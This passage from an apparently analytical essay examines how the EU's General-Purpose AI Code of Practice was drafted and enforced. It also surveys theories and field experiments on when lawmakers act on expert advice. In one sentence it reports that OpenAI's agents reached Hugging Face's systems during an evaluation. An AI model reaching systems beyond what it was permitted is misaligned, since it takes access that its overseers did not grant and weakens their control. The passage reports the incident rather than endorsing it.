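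In the final text, the duty is in an appendix on model evaluations. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent external evaluators test the model unless they can show that it is similarly safe to one that already complies with the code, or that they were unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. In March the drafters had wanted outsiders to carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", which is a bigger job. Someone who only tests a model can report what it can do, but may have no say on whether the company has judged the risk correctly.

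The clause became narrower over the eight months but also harder to evade. A model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors will struggle to qualify for the "similarly safe" exemption, which is good because such models most need outside testing. The exemption for companies that cannot find an evaluator worries me more than it seems to have worried the drafters.

 The company runs the search and makes the choice itself, and in a field with few qualified evaluators even an honest search may fail.

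### The list of risks

The drafters also shortened the list of risks that every signatory must treat as systemic.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Listed | Listed | Listed |
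| Loss of control | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed | Listed |
| Automated AI research | Listed separately | Under loss of human oversight | Under loss of control | Under loss of control |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Listed | Listed | For possible consideration only | Not listed |

Discrimination was the only risk the drafters really removed from the list. They explained in the third draft that they had kept risks specific to the most capable models, and that other laws or other parts of the AI Act dealt better with the rest. Their legal argument was good, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", and a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants. But the change also moved the code towards catastrophic risks and away from everyday harms. Tucker and colleagues later criticised the same emphasis in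 the UN Panel's report. A company can still choose to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, but the code no longer requires it.

### Who had access to the drafters

Before the AI Office had appointed anyone, Zenner and Kutterer predicted that AI companies would "still dominate the drafting process", because they would get their own workshops in addition to the meetings open to everyone. They also pointed out that the code was voluntary, so companies could ignore it. That gave companies leverage that a charity did not have, because a code without the main developers' signatures would have been a failure for its drafters.

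The European Commission's web page on the drafting process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, justifies the workshops by describing providers as the code's "main addressees". The Act partly supports this, since it names providers among those the AI Office may invite to take part. The Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) that all participants would receive minutes of the provider workshops. The chairs also met representatives of the member states and a working group of the European Parliament.

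The chairs eventually announced plans for additional workshops with civil society and with companies that build on other firms' models, in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). By then the timetable already included a fourth round of provider workshops. The Commission had a good reason to hold the provider workshops, since the drafters needed to hear from engineers about what was feasible, but that does not explain why the other groups had to wait until the last round.

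The drafters' notes show some of the changes that companies won. In the first draft, a company had to send the AI Office its safety report before deciding to release a model. Providers objected that this looked like a request for permission, and in the second draft the report was due only by the time of release. The first draft also required the company to use the same report for its own decision. Some respondents warned that lawyers might then insist on approving any internal research into risks, and the drafters dropped the requirement. In March they removed all the numerical performance indicators, which some participants had misread as compulsory.

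Companies could also object on legal grounds. Freshfields noted that the first draft contained obligations that were not in the AI Act, and a code meant to help companies comply with a law is hard to defend when it goes beyond that law. For example, the second draft required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with redactions. In the third, the drafters limited this to cases where publication was necessary to assess or reduce risk. They wanted to align the text with the Act, although they acknowledged that publishing such documents was already common in the industry.

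Some changes did not favour the companies. Participants complained that 12 months was too short a time to keep records of serious incidents, and the drafters raised it to 36. The drafters also added the fixed reporting deadlines after participants asked for clearer ones. Judging by the notes, companies protected their freedom to release models without anyone's permission, but did not get rid of outside testing or incident reports.

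These notes are limited evidence because the drafters wrote them and had an interest in looking responsive. The drafters also mostly attributed objections to "providers" or "stakeholders" without naming anyone. A reader cannot tell whether one company or twenty asked for a change, or whether the drafters would have made it anyway.

### Who signed

After publication, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the 27 member states, confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. Governments thus endorsed the text without negotiating it line by line.

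In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the start-ups whose prospects had worried France and Germany, had also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show another way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

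The number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach. The European Commission listed 28 full signatories in April 2026. By September the list had lost eight of them and gained one, but none of the eight was a leading model developer, so the code's coverage of frontier models hardly changed. The absence of some large developers matters much more. Neither list includes Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Meta and Zhipu had both accepted the Seoul commitments, which have no legal backing. Legal backing may therefore make companies less willing to sign a code, although a company that does not sign must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU.

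The signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which is meant to ensure that they apply the code consistently. In September 2026, after more than a year of rapid change in AI, the Commission's page still gave the code's publication date as July 2025 and mentioned no revision. The AI Office can encourage updates, but the drafters noted in the third draft that signatories would have to sign each one. Some companies that accepted the first version might therefore refuse to sign a stricter one.

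### What the law adds

The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), published by SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

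These powers enforce the Act, not the code. All three drafts state that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. But the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and the Act requires it to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. A company that signs the code and then ignores it would lose those advantages and still be liable for any breach of the Act.

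Using these powers requires people who understand frontier models. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, defended the code at a summit in India in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *How the EU’s GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026), he said that many companies were already following many of the code's measures to reduce risk. He also wanted the AI Office to have the means to deal with such powerful companies on equal terms.

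The law also limits what the code can cover. The Act regulates models that companies place on the EU market, so a model used only internally is at the edge of its scope. The third draft required companies only to "consider" telling the AI Office about a powerful model that they used significantly in-house but did not intend to sell in the EU. This gap is notable because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, not while working for a customer.

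The code gets most of its force from the law and most of its detail from the experts. Article 55 binds frontier developers with or without the code, and the threat that the Commission would write its own rules gave companies a reason to cooperate. The drafters added the list of four risks and the requirement for outside testing, neither of which is in Article 55. The article requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the drafters set specific deadlines adapted from the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. Other drafters could have written a much weaker code under the same law.

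At the session in India, the moderator suggested that other countries could sign up to the standards in the safety chapter. They could adopt the text easily enough, since it is public and most of the leading American developers already accept it. But the AI Office would not enforce the standards or impose fines there, and without a law of their own, these countries would be asking companies for another voluntary promise.

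## Theories of when governments follow expert advice

The experts who drafted the EU's code had legal backing from the start, which most expert panels lack. Political scientists and economists have tried to explain why governments act on some advice but not other advice, and they disagree mainly about how much the experts matter compared with timing, organised interests and money. It is worth asking what result would show each explanation to be wrong.

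### Uncertain officials and experts who agree

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of *International Organization*, argues that governments often don't know their own interests on technical problems, although older theories of foreign policy assume they do. Officials may be unable to tell what their actions will lead to, or success may depend on what other states choose. They then look for specialists to explain the problem, and the explanation can change what the officials want.

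The specialists who matter most in this account belong to an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts with a shared policy aim. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, and they agree on what causes the problem, how to judge evidence about it and what kind of policy would help. The term is narrower than the everyday idea of a scientific community. Economists as a whole are a profession, but the followers of Keynes could be an epistemic community because they agree on what to do. Haas expects members to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, which an interest group would not do.

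An appointed panel is not necessarily an epistemic community. If the appointing body chooses members from every school of thought, they may share standards of evidence but no policy aim.

Experts gain influence in stages. A crisis or an unfamiliar problem makes officials unsure what to do. Experts tell them what causes what, who would gain or lose from a policy, and which options won't work. Some experts then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their influence can outlast the crisis. Officials they have persuaded in one country may then persuade officials in another.

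If this is right, we should expect governments to move towards the experts' view when officials are uncertain and the experts agree, and to decide on political grounds when the experts split into factions. Haas also explains how to test this by comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and policy before and after they became active. If both groups of countries adopted the same policy at the same time, the experts probably did not cause it.

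The article contains evidence against a strong version of the theory. States have often reacted differently to the same agreed findings. Haas cites studies of how Britain and the United States assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, and how Canada and the United States regulated the weedkiller alachlor. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. He found that experts could agree only in areas away from the main political fights.

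Influential experts do not always bring states together. In talks on international commodity trade, new research led to a consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy collapsed. A researcher who counted only signed agreements would record this as a failure of expert advice, although the outcome matched what the experts believed.

*Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research still looked narrowly at groups of scientists and relied on single cases. A single case can show that experts advised a government and that the government agreed with them, but it is much weaker evidence of what the government would have done without them.

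### Policy windows

In Haas's theory, a crisis is one of several reasons for seeking advice. The American political scientist John Kingdon put timing at the centre of his own theory in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. According to DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon's theory is meant for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

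Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. The first contains the conditions that officials see as problems. The second contains the proposals that specialists have worked out, often years earlier and for some other purpose. The third, the political stream, includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three streams. That person is usually a policy entrepreneur, meaning an official, expert or campaigner who puts time and reputation into promoting a proposal.

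Experts should therefore draft their proposals before a crisis. Politicians can move on to another problem before anyone has designed a solution to the first, so a panel that starts drafting when a crisis begins may finish after ministers have lost interest. Most policy windows, the periods when politicians are open to acting on a problem, close without any major change in policy.

A proposal that reaches the agenda may still not be adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines success as the formal adoption of one idea over its competitors. A policy window also creates an opportunity for rival proposals, including some that would weaken existing rules.

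Kingdon's theory implies that the same proposal should fail while one stream is missing and have a good chance when all three come together. It would count against the theory if governments regularly adopted major expert proposals with no change in attention or political mood. Haas allows for something close to this, because experts who hold posts inside a ministry can shape its decisions long after public attention has faded. His account is probably better suited to routine technical rules, and Kingdon's to expensive or disputed ones.

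### Accidents and the groups that use them

Kingdon listed disasters among the things that draw attention to a problem. Birkland (1998) systematically examined natural disasters and industrial accidents in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that moves an issue up the political agenda. Most of the events in the study changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and some led interest groups to mobilise.

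Birkland found that after a focusing event, groups often try either to expand the issue or to contain it. After an oil spill, for example, an environmental group has reason to blame the whole industry, while the shipowner would rather blame one captain's mistake. Which account prevails depends partly on who was already organised, so a field with many scientists and campaigners will react differently from one in which only the industry has a permanent office in the capital.

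In this theory, an accident creates an opportunity for reform, but a government is likely to adopt safety rules only if an organised group is ready to use it. If accidents in two fields cause similar harm, more reform should follow in the field with a prepared group. If reform followed just as often where nobody had organised, the groups would not have the effect the theory claims.

Experts can also create the shock themselves. Haas points out that a scientific report covered in the newspapers can put pressure on the public and politicians at the same time. A panel could therefore help create the political opening it needs, although a report provides no televised images of victims and opponents can attack its methods.

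### Relevant, credible and legitimate

Well-timed advice can still go unused. Cash and colleagues (2003) suggest in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that efforts to apply science are more likely to work when they strengthen salience, credibility and legitimacy at the same time. They drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a paper on how scientists warn the public about eruptions.

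*From regional climate models to usable information* defines information as salient, or relevant, if it meets the needs of decision-makers, credible if it satisfies accepted scientific standards, and legitimate if the process that produced it was fair and took account of the values and interests of those affected. The information has to be good enough in all three respects, so excellent science cannot make up for a process that much of the audience considers unfair.

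Improving one quality can damage another, as in Oweke's dilemma over how closely governments should be involved in a panel. A report that answers exactly the question a minister asked is relevant but may look as if it was written to suit the minister. Some organisations employ people to manage these trade-offs. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* describes how WHO staff help scientists reach consensus and present the results to decision-makers.

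The claim that advice must be relevant, credible and legitimate to have much effect is testable, at least in principle. Advice that lacks any one of these qualities should have little effect, and frequent exceptions would refute the claim. The test is difficult because the qualities are judgements made by an audience, and a finance ministry may judge a report quite differently from a health ministry. Researchers have to measure these judgements before the government decides. Otherwise they may end up calling advice legitimate just because the government accepted it.

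The evidence also comes from sustainable development, where users often want the advice, such as farmers who ask for a rainfall forecast and hope that it is right. A minister may instead hope that the experts are wrong if their advice would mean imposing an expensive rule.

### When it pays a state to comply

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, argues that because no world government can force a state to keep a promise, an agreement lasts only if each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. He calls such an agreement self-enforcing and develops the idea in his book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). In this account, expert advice matters when it changes a state's estimate of its own gains and losses.

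Suppose a state gains 8 units, perhaps billions of dollars, by ignoring a safety code. Ignoring the code also adds a probability *p* of a disaster that would cost the state 100 units. The state complies if the expected loss, *p* × 100, is more than 8.

If experts put *p* at 0.05, the expected loss is 5, and the state defects because ignoring the code leaves it 3 better off. If they put *p* at 0.10, the expected loss is 10 and the state complies. The threshold is 0.08, so in this example experts who raise their estimate from 0.01 to 0.06 do not change anyone's decision, even though the increase is important information about the danger.

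A penalty can make a state comply, just as a higher probability can. With *p* still at 0.05, a certain penalty of 4 raises the expected loss from ignoring the code from 5 to 9, and the state complies. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty's expected value is 2 and the total expected loss is 7, which is too low. They would have to catch more than three-quarters of violations for the state to comply.

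If the state would instead bear only 20 of the 100, with the rest falling on other countries, its own expected loss is just 2 even at *p* = 0.10. It therefore defects, although the expected loss to the world is 10. It would comply for its own sake only if its estimate of *p* exceeded 0.40. The penalty of 4 is no longer enough to change its choice, because it raises the state's total expected loss only to 6.

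| Extra probability of disaster | State's own loss | Penalty | Expected cost of ignoring the code | Gain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 8 | Ignore |
| 0.10 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 8 | Comply |
| 0.05 | 100 | 4 | 9 | 8 | Comply |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 8 | Ignore |
| 0.10 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 | Ignore |
| 0.10 | 20 | 7 | 9 | 8 | Comply |

In the fourth row, the experts may have convinced everyone without changing the state's conduct. Other countries could pay the state to comply instead of penalizing it. Their expected loss is 8, so a payment of 7 would leave both sides 1 better off. But each of those countries would prefer the others to pay, and the state has an incentive to exaggerate its cost of compliance.

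Penalties have a similar weakness, because the countries that impose them usually suffer too. If cutting off trade with a violator would do them more harm than good, the violator can assume that they won't do it. Barrett admires the ozone treaty partly because its restrictions on trade with outsiders were worth applying. In his models, though, few states tend to stay in an agreement when cooperation would achieve the most, and a treaty with many members may require little that they would not have done anyway.

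The example leaves out how one state's choice affects another's. If rivals are ignoring the code, a disaster may be likely whatever this state does, so its compliance prevents less harm. The state may also fall further behind them by complying. Both effects make defection more attractive, which is one reason states insist on knowing whether others comply.

Barrett's logic also assumes that officials can work with probabilities. Haas quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought officials can usually list the possible outcomes but not say how likely each one is. If Elster is right, experts do more than adjust ministers' existing estimates of how likely a disaster is, and may be the first to tell them that it is possible. Barrett's logic still makes a testable prediction that a state would not keep an expensive promise for long if breaking it brought no penalty and did the state little harm.

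### Who chooses the experts

Critics of expert advice have asked whether governments follow experts or choose experts who will agree with them. If governments choose experts who will agree, policy would match the advice even though the advice had no effect. A researcher who saw only the match could easily mistake it for the influence of an epistemic community.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), a study of American science advisers, Sheila Jasanoff argues that people negotiate the line between science and policy. In her view, deciding which questions are technical and who is qualified to answer them is partly a political choice. Roger Pielke, in *The Honest Broker* (2007), worries about experts who present their own policy preferences as if the science required them. He thinks they should either argue openly for a policy or set out a range of options for others to choose from.

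Haas concedes much of this. Officials sometimes ask for advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to have someone to blame if it fails. They may also use uncertain findings as a reason to wait until somebody else is responsible. He replies that officials cannot always control the people they bring in. Experts a government appoints for political reasons may push it towards goals it never intended. He mentions company scientists who kept to their findings about the ozone layer against their employer's immediate interest. Another example is C. Everett Koop, a US surgeon general who personally opposed abortion but resisted pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds.

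These examples show that experts can resist pressure, but not how often they do. More convincing evidence would come from collecting cases in which a panel contradicted the government that appointed it and checking what the government did next. Field experiments with randomly chosen lawmakers also avoid selection bias.

Some critics go further and doubt that any expert can be neutral. Funding bodies influence which questions scientists study, and scientists' careers depend on producing answers that their colleagues value. Haas accepts that this happens but denies that it affects every discipline in the same way. He expects rival groups of scientists to find and correct many of the distortions over time. He notes that even Nazi medicine and Trofim Lysenko's politically favoured theories of heredity in the Soviet Union came to an end. But Lysenko's ideas damaged Soviet biology for decades,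 and a government that has to decide this year cannot wait that long for errors to be corrected.

Another objection, on democratic grounds, is that when specialists settle a question, the public has less chance to influence it, and a narrowly trained group may overlook what a policy is for. Haas answers that politicians still make the final choice. But he also says that experts can limit the alternatives by declaring some of them unworkable, and ministers may not know that those options existed.

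### Consensus and the unlikely disaster

An agreed statement from experts can hide the outcomes that matter most, although governments are said to like unanimous advice. Suppose eight of ten experts estimate the probability in Barrett's problem at 0.05 and two at 0.40. A panel that reports the figure most members accept will give 0.05, and a state that bears the whole loss will ignore the code. It would comply at 0.12, the average of the ten estimates. The advice leaves out the minority's concern even though no expert lied or lowered an estimate.

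Averaging the estimates is also risky, because one extreme estimate can largely determine the result. If nine experts say 0.02 and one says 0.90, the average is about 0.11. Supporters of consensus can reasonably say that it protects governments from this problem. It is better to publish the spread of estimates and the minority's reasons, so that a minister can see whether the high figure rests on an argument the others have not answered.

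Experts have a reason not to publish their disagreements. If their influence comes from agreement, as Haas argues, every published disagreement gives opponents an excuse to delay. The panel has to choose between a simple message and a full account of the danger, and it may choose before anyone outside it has seen the estimates.

### Explaining events afterwards

Kingdon's theory is the easiest to apply after the fact, because one can always say that a window was open if a government adopted a proposal and that one of the streams was missing if it didn't. In *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, Cairney (2017) says that the flexible concepts that made the theory popular are also its weakness. He thinks most scholars apply it superficially and do not connect its concepts to their results. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn that people may mistake a metaphor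 for a model, which makes it harder to develop testable theories.

Defenders can answer this by deciding in advance what counts as each stream. They might measure attention by the number of parliamentary questions, treat a finished draft as evidence of a proposal, and count a change of government as a political opening. They should then examine the windows that closed without action as well as the successful ones. If the measures do no better than chance at separating the two, the theory has failed in that field.

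The other accounts also need estimates made before the outcome is known. Barrett's model, for example, is useful only with an advance estimate of what a state would gain by breaking an agreement. Someone who already knows that the state broke it can always find a gain large enough to explain why.

| Account | What should matter most | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Haas | Officials are uncertain and experts agree | Countries with and without active experts adopt the same policy at the same time |
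| Kingdon | Problem, proposal and politics coincide | Governments regularly adopt major proposals outside such periods |
| Birkland | Organised groups are ready to use a visible harm | Reform follows accidents just as often where nobody has organised |
| Cash and colleagues | The audience finds the advice relevant, credible and legitimate | Governments often act on advice that clearly lacks one of these qualities |
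| Barrett | Breaking the agreement costs a state more than it gains | States keep expensive promises with no penalty and little harm to themselves |

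## Experiments and surveys on how lawmakers respond to experts

Several teams of researchers have tested expert advice on randomly chosen politicians. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, describe one such field experiment on AI policy, which studied people going about their normal work. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

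### Facts and stories about AI

The emails came in six versions. Some offices received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. Others received neutral information about AI with a fact sheet. A control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also differed in whether they framed AI as an issue of technological competition or of ethics. All six versions invited the office to a webinar for state legislators in December.

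Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. They conclude that the two worked equally well, and that legislators were as interested in ethics as in competition.

Both figures are relative to the response rate among control offices. If 5% of those offices had responded, for example, expert information would have raised the rate to 6.4% and stories to 6.7%, and more than 90% of offices would still not have responded to the email.

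In an article on the London School of Economics website, Schiff and Schiff write that narratives can be "just as persuasive" as expert information, but a count of clicks cannot support that claim. A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an assistant, was curious, not that the legislator agreed with anything or voted for it. Part of the increase in clicks may also have come from the links themselves, since a story or a fact sheet about AI is probably more tempting than a think tank's home page.

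The result still fits poorly with Haas's theory that officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem look for specialists to explain it. AI was one of the least familiar problems for a state legislator in 2021, yet the story of one man's arrest attracted as much attention as the facts did. Haas could answer that an email from a single think tank is not the agreed view of a community of experts.

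Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI engaged more, as did offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. The second pattern makes it harder to spread expertise cheaply, because the legislatures with the least access to information were also the least likely to take it up.

Experiments on other subjects have also used email. In *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) emailed about 6,500 state legislators twice about childhood trauma and its effects on mental health. Adding local economic data made Democrats, but not Republicans, more likely to open the emails. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* describes a trial during the Covid-19 pandemic in which researchers sent state legislators on health committees and their staff up to 75 short research summaries over about a year. These legislators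 published 24% more social media posts containing research language than the control group. Posting is public, so it is stronger evidence of engagement than a click, but a politician can use the language of research without changing position.

### Briefings on real bills

In *Legislating while Learning*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer (2018) measured whether legislators cosponsored bills, which is closer to a decision. Cosponsoring means publicly signing a bill as a supporter. The experiment covered 76 legislators in the lower house of an unnamed American state and 16 bills to help military veterans. A staff member of the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, privately briefed each legislator on four randomly chosen bills. The briefings explained the problem each bill addressed, how it would change the law and what it would cost.

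Because each legislator was briefed on some bills and not others, Zelizer could compare 304 briefed combinations of legislator and bill with 912 unbriefed ones. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 1.1 to 9.6 points. There were 41 cosponsorships among the briefed combinations, compared with about 25 expected at the unbriefed rate.

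One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, which was described in the briefing. Legislators who heard about the error were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, even though the sponsor had corrected it by the time of the vote. Zelizer picked out this case after the fact, and one bill is weak evidence. But it is the only test here of an expert's warning rather than encouragement, and the warning seems to have reduced support for the bill.

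The briefings mainly influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills, and had little effect on those who rarely did. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), an article based on the same experiment, Zelizer concludes that better information made the legislature more polarised because it helped sympathetic members act on their sympathies without changing the others' positions.

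Two further studies in the dissertation are more encouraging. Legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague also became more likely to cosponsor the bill, and this indirect effect was almost 80% as large as that of a briefing. An adviser with time for only a few meetings can therefore reach more legislators than those they meet. In the other study, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed some bills, again chosen at random. Support for those bills rose, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Private briefings and group discussions may therefore have opposite effects on polarisation, although the discussion study compared bills, which gave Zelizer a smaller sample.

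The conditions were unusually favourable to a briefing. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and the house had no veterans committee, so the caucus was filling a gap. On AI, legislators hear from many interested parties. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) found that participants in a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. A single briefing would probably sway fewer legislators if they had already heard the opposite from someone else, but none of these experiments tested that.

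### The same facts from a lobbyist

In an interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, Zelizer said he held the briefing meetings in person. Some of the effect could have come from a friendly visit rather than the facts. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer partly tested this in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023). A year after the first experiment, they returned to the same house and had two people give the same information about veterans' bills. One was the caucus staff member, and the other was a disabled veteran who campaigned for veterans, had once interned there and knew many of the legislators.

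Who met whom was decided at random. The campaigner held 22 of his 24 planned meetings, which had no detectable effect. After the staff member's briefings, legislators were about 4 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill. The raw difference was over 10 points, but the staff member had by chance been assigned a more favourable mix of bills, and the 4-point estimate corrects for that.

Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators a page of research on student aid or building grants and asked them to tweet their support. The research made no difference to how many legislators tweeted. These results are weaker evidence about how lawmakers respond to expertise, since some legislators may never have seen the emails and a tweet is a small favour to a lobbyist.

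The comparison in the southern state suggests that a friendly visit is not enough, and that legislators discount what they hear from someone with a cause. This modestly supports the European Union's decision to appoint drafters without financial interests in the industry. The support is limited because the campaigner met so few people and had a cause rather than something to sell.

Calling an adviser neutral may not help much either. *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators* draws on interviews in California's legislature, where political leaders appoint committees' research staff. "Just saying you're non-partisan doesn't make you non-partisan," one interviewee said of the official research offices. A research staff member with no scientific training found lobbyists "really helpful" for digesting studies. A legislature that hires staff for loyalty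 instead of knowledge may therefore end up relying on lobbyists, whose advice it has most reason to discount.

### Brazilian mayors who changed a policy

A cosponsored bill may never become law, but *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) followed advice through to a working policy. The subjects were the mayors of 1,818 Brazilian municipalities at a 2016 convention for newly elected mayors. The researchers randomly invited 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local instructor presented results from several trials showing that such letters work, and handed out a short summary.

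Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months after the session and reached 81% of them. In the control group, 31.7% of municipalities were using reminder letters. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, or about a third.

Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, and those who came may have been keener on collecting taxes to begin with. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not. The invitation raised adoption by roughly 4 percentage points. Dividing that by the attendance rate gives an effect of about 10 points on those who attended.

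The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% interval from just below zero to almost 21. Two other findings make a real effect more likely. Tax officials, who had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, gave much the same answers as mayors, and the session had no effect on the use of online procurement, which it had not covered.

Hjort and colleagues list the main limits of their study: reminder letters are cheap, easy to send and politically harmless, and a trusted association of municipalities hosted the session. They also cannot rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

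"How Research Affects Policy" argues that Brazilian mayors resemble heads of government because voters elect them directly and they control policy in their own areas. The resemblance is weakest on competition, which matters most for an AI code. Tax reminder letters bring in money whether or not the next town sends them, so a mayor has no rival to worry about. A president who restrains the country's AI developers may see a competitor gain from it, which is the problem at the centre of Barrett's theory of agreements. Better information would solve the mayors' problem, which was not knowing that the letters work, but it would not remove the president's risk of losing ground to a competitor.

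| Study | Subjects | Treatment | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state offices | Email with facts or a story about AI | Clicks, webinar sign-ups and attendance | Up 28% (facts) or 34% (story), relative to control |
| Zelizer | 76 state legislators, 16 bills | Private briefing by caucus staff | Cosponsorship | Up 5.4 points from 8.1% (interval 1.1 to 9.6) |
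| Camp and colleagues, southern state | 81 state legislators, 16 bills | Briefing by caucus staff or a campaigner | Cosponsorship | Up about 4 points (staff); none detected (campaigner) |
| Hjort and colleagues | 1,818 municipalities | Session on research for mayors | Policy in use 15 to 24 months later | Up 10.3 points from 31.7% (interval −0.1 to 20.7) |

### Good news, bad news and uncertainty

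Hjort and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials, mostly mayors, to study how findings change officials' beliefs, which has to happen before the findings can change policy. Each official first guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. To learn what a real study had found, they could then give up tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. After seeing the result, they moved their estimates an average of about 30% of the way towards it, though about a quarter of them did not change their estimates at all.

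The officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though the paper's rough calculations suggest that the difference should have been larger. They reacted to disappointing results about as much as to pleasing ones.

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show policymakers, development staff and researchers the results of real evaluations. The policymakers initially expected the most from the programmes and were the most certain of their expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes than the other groups did. Participants changed their minds more when the news was good, and they paid little attention to confidence intervals.

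The two studies reached different conclusions about how officials respond to bad news, and neither establishes how a minister would respond to a warning about AI, because both dealt with how well a social programme works rather than how likely a disaster is. But if officials do tend to ignore intervals, readers of a panel report that gives a 5% chance of disaster, with a range from 1% to 40%, may remember only the 5%. The panel would then have to explain in words what the high end means, as well as publish the spread of estimates.

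### Programmes in Congress

National legislators are harder to experiment on, and much of the evidence about them comes from people with a stake in the programme being studied. One programme, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, matches researchers with offices in the US Congress. Green, Crowley and Scott explain in the *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* that its staff first find out what evidence an office needs, then prepare a network of researchers to answer quickly, and try to keep the two sides working together.

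*Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that a pilot with ten congressional offices produced 79 requests for evidence on children and young people. A randomised trial followed in 2019, and the article reports that the programme affected how much members used research in legislation. It also claims that no earlier experiment had proved that any method of increasing the use of evidence works. That claim goes too far, because Zelizer had published the results of the briefings on veterans' bills in 2018.

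Counting research in the text of bills also has a weakness, because a sponsor can add a study after deciding what the bill should do. Asking staff directly is no more reliable, since they have an obvious reason to say that they consult research. Crowley and other researchers did this with a questionnaire on research use given to 80 congressional staff, described in the *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*.

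The evidence on the effects of briefing Congress about AI itself is even weaker. The Senate AI Working Group held forums with more than 150 experts from developers, universities, trade unions and civil rights groups. The senators said the forums helped them understand the issues and informed a policy roadmap. That is probably true, but no comparison shows what the roadmap would have contained without the forums. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out the programme of a three-day course held at Stanford that August, but does not cover what participants did afterwards.

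Timing limits all such efforts, as Kingdon's theory suggests. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a review of earlier studies, notes that academic research usually takes years, while a legislator may have only weeks or months to promote a measure.

### What state legislators thought about AI rules

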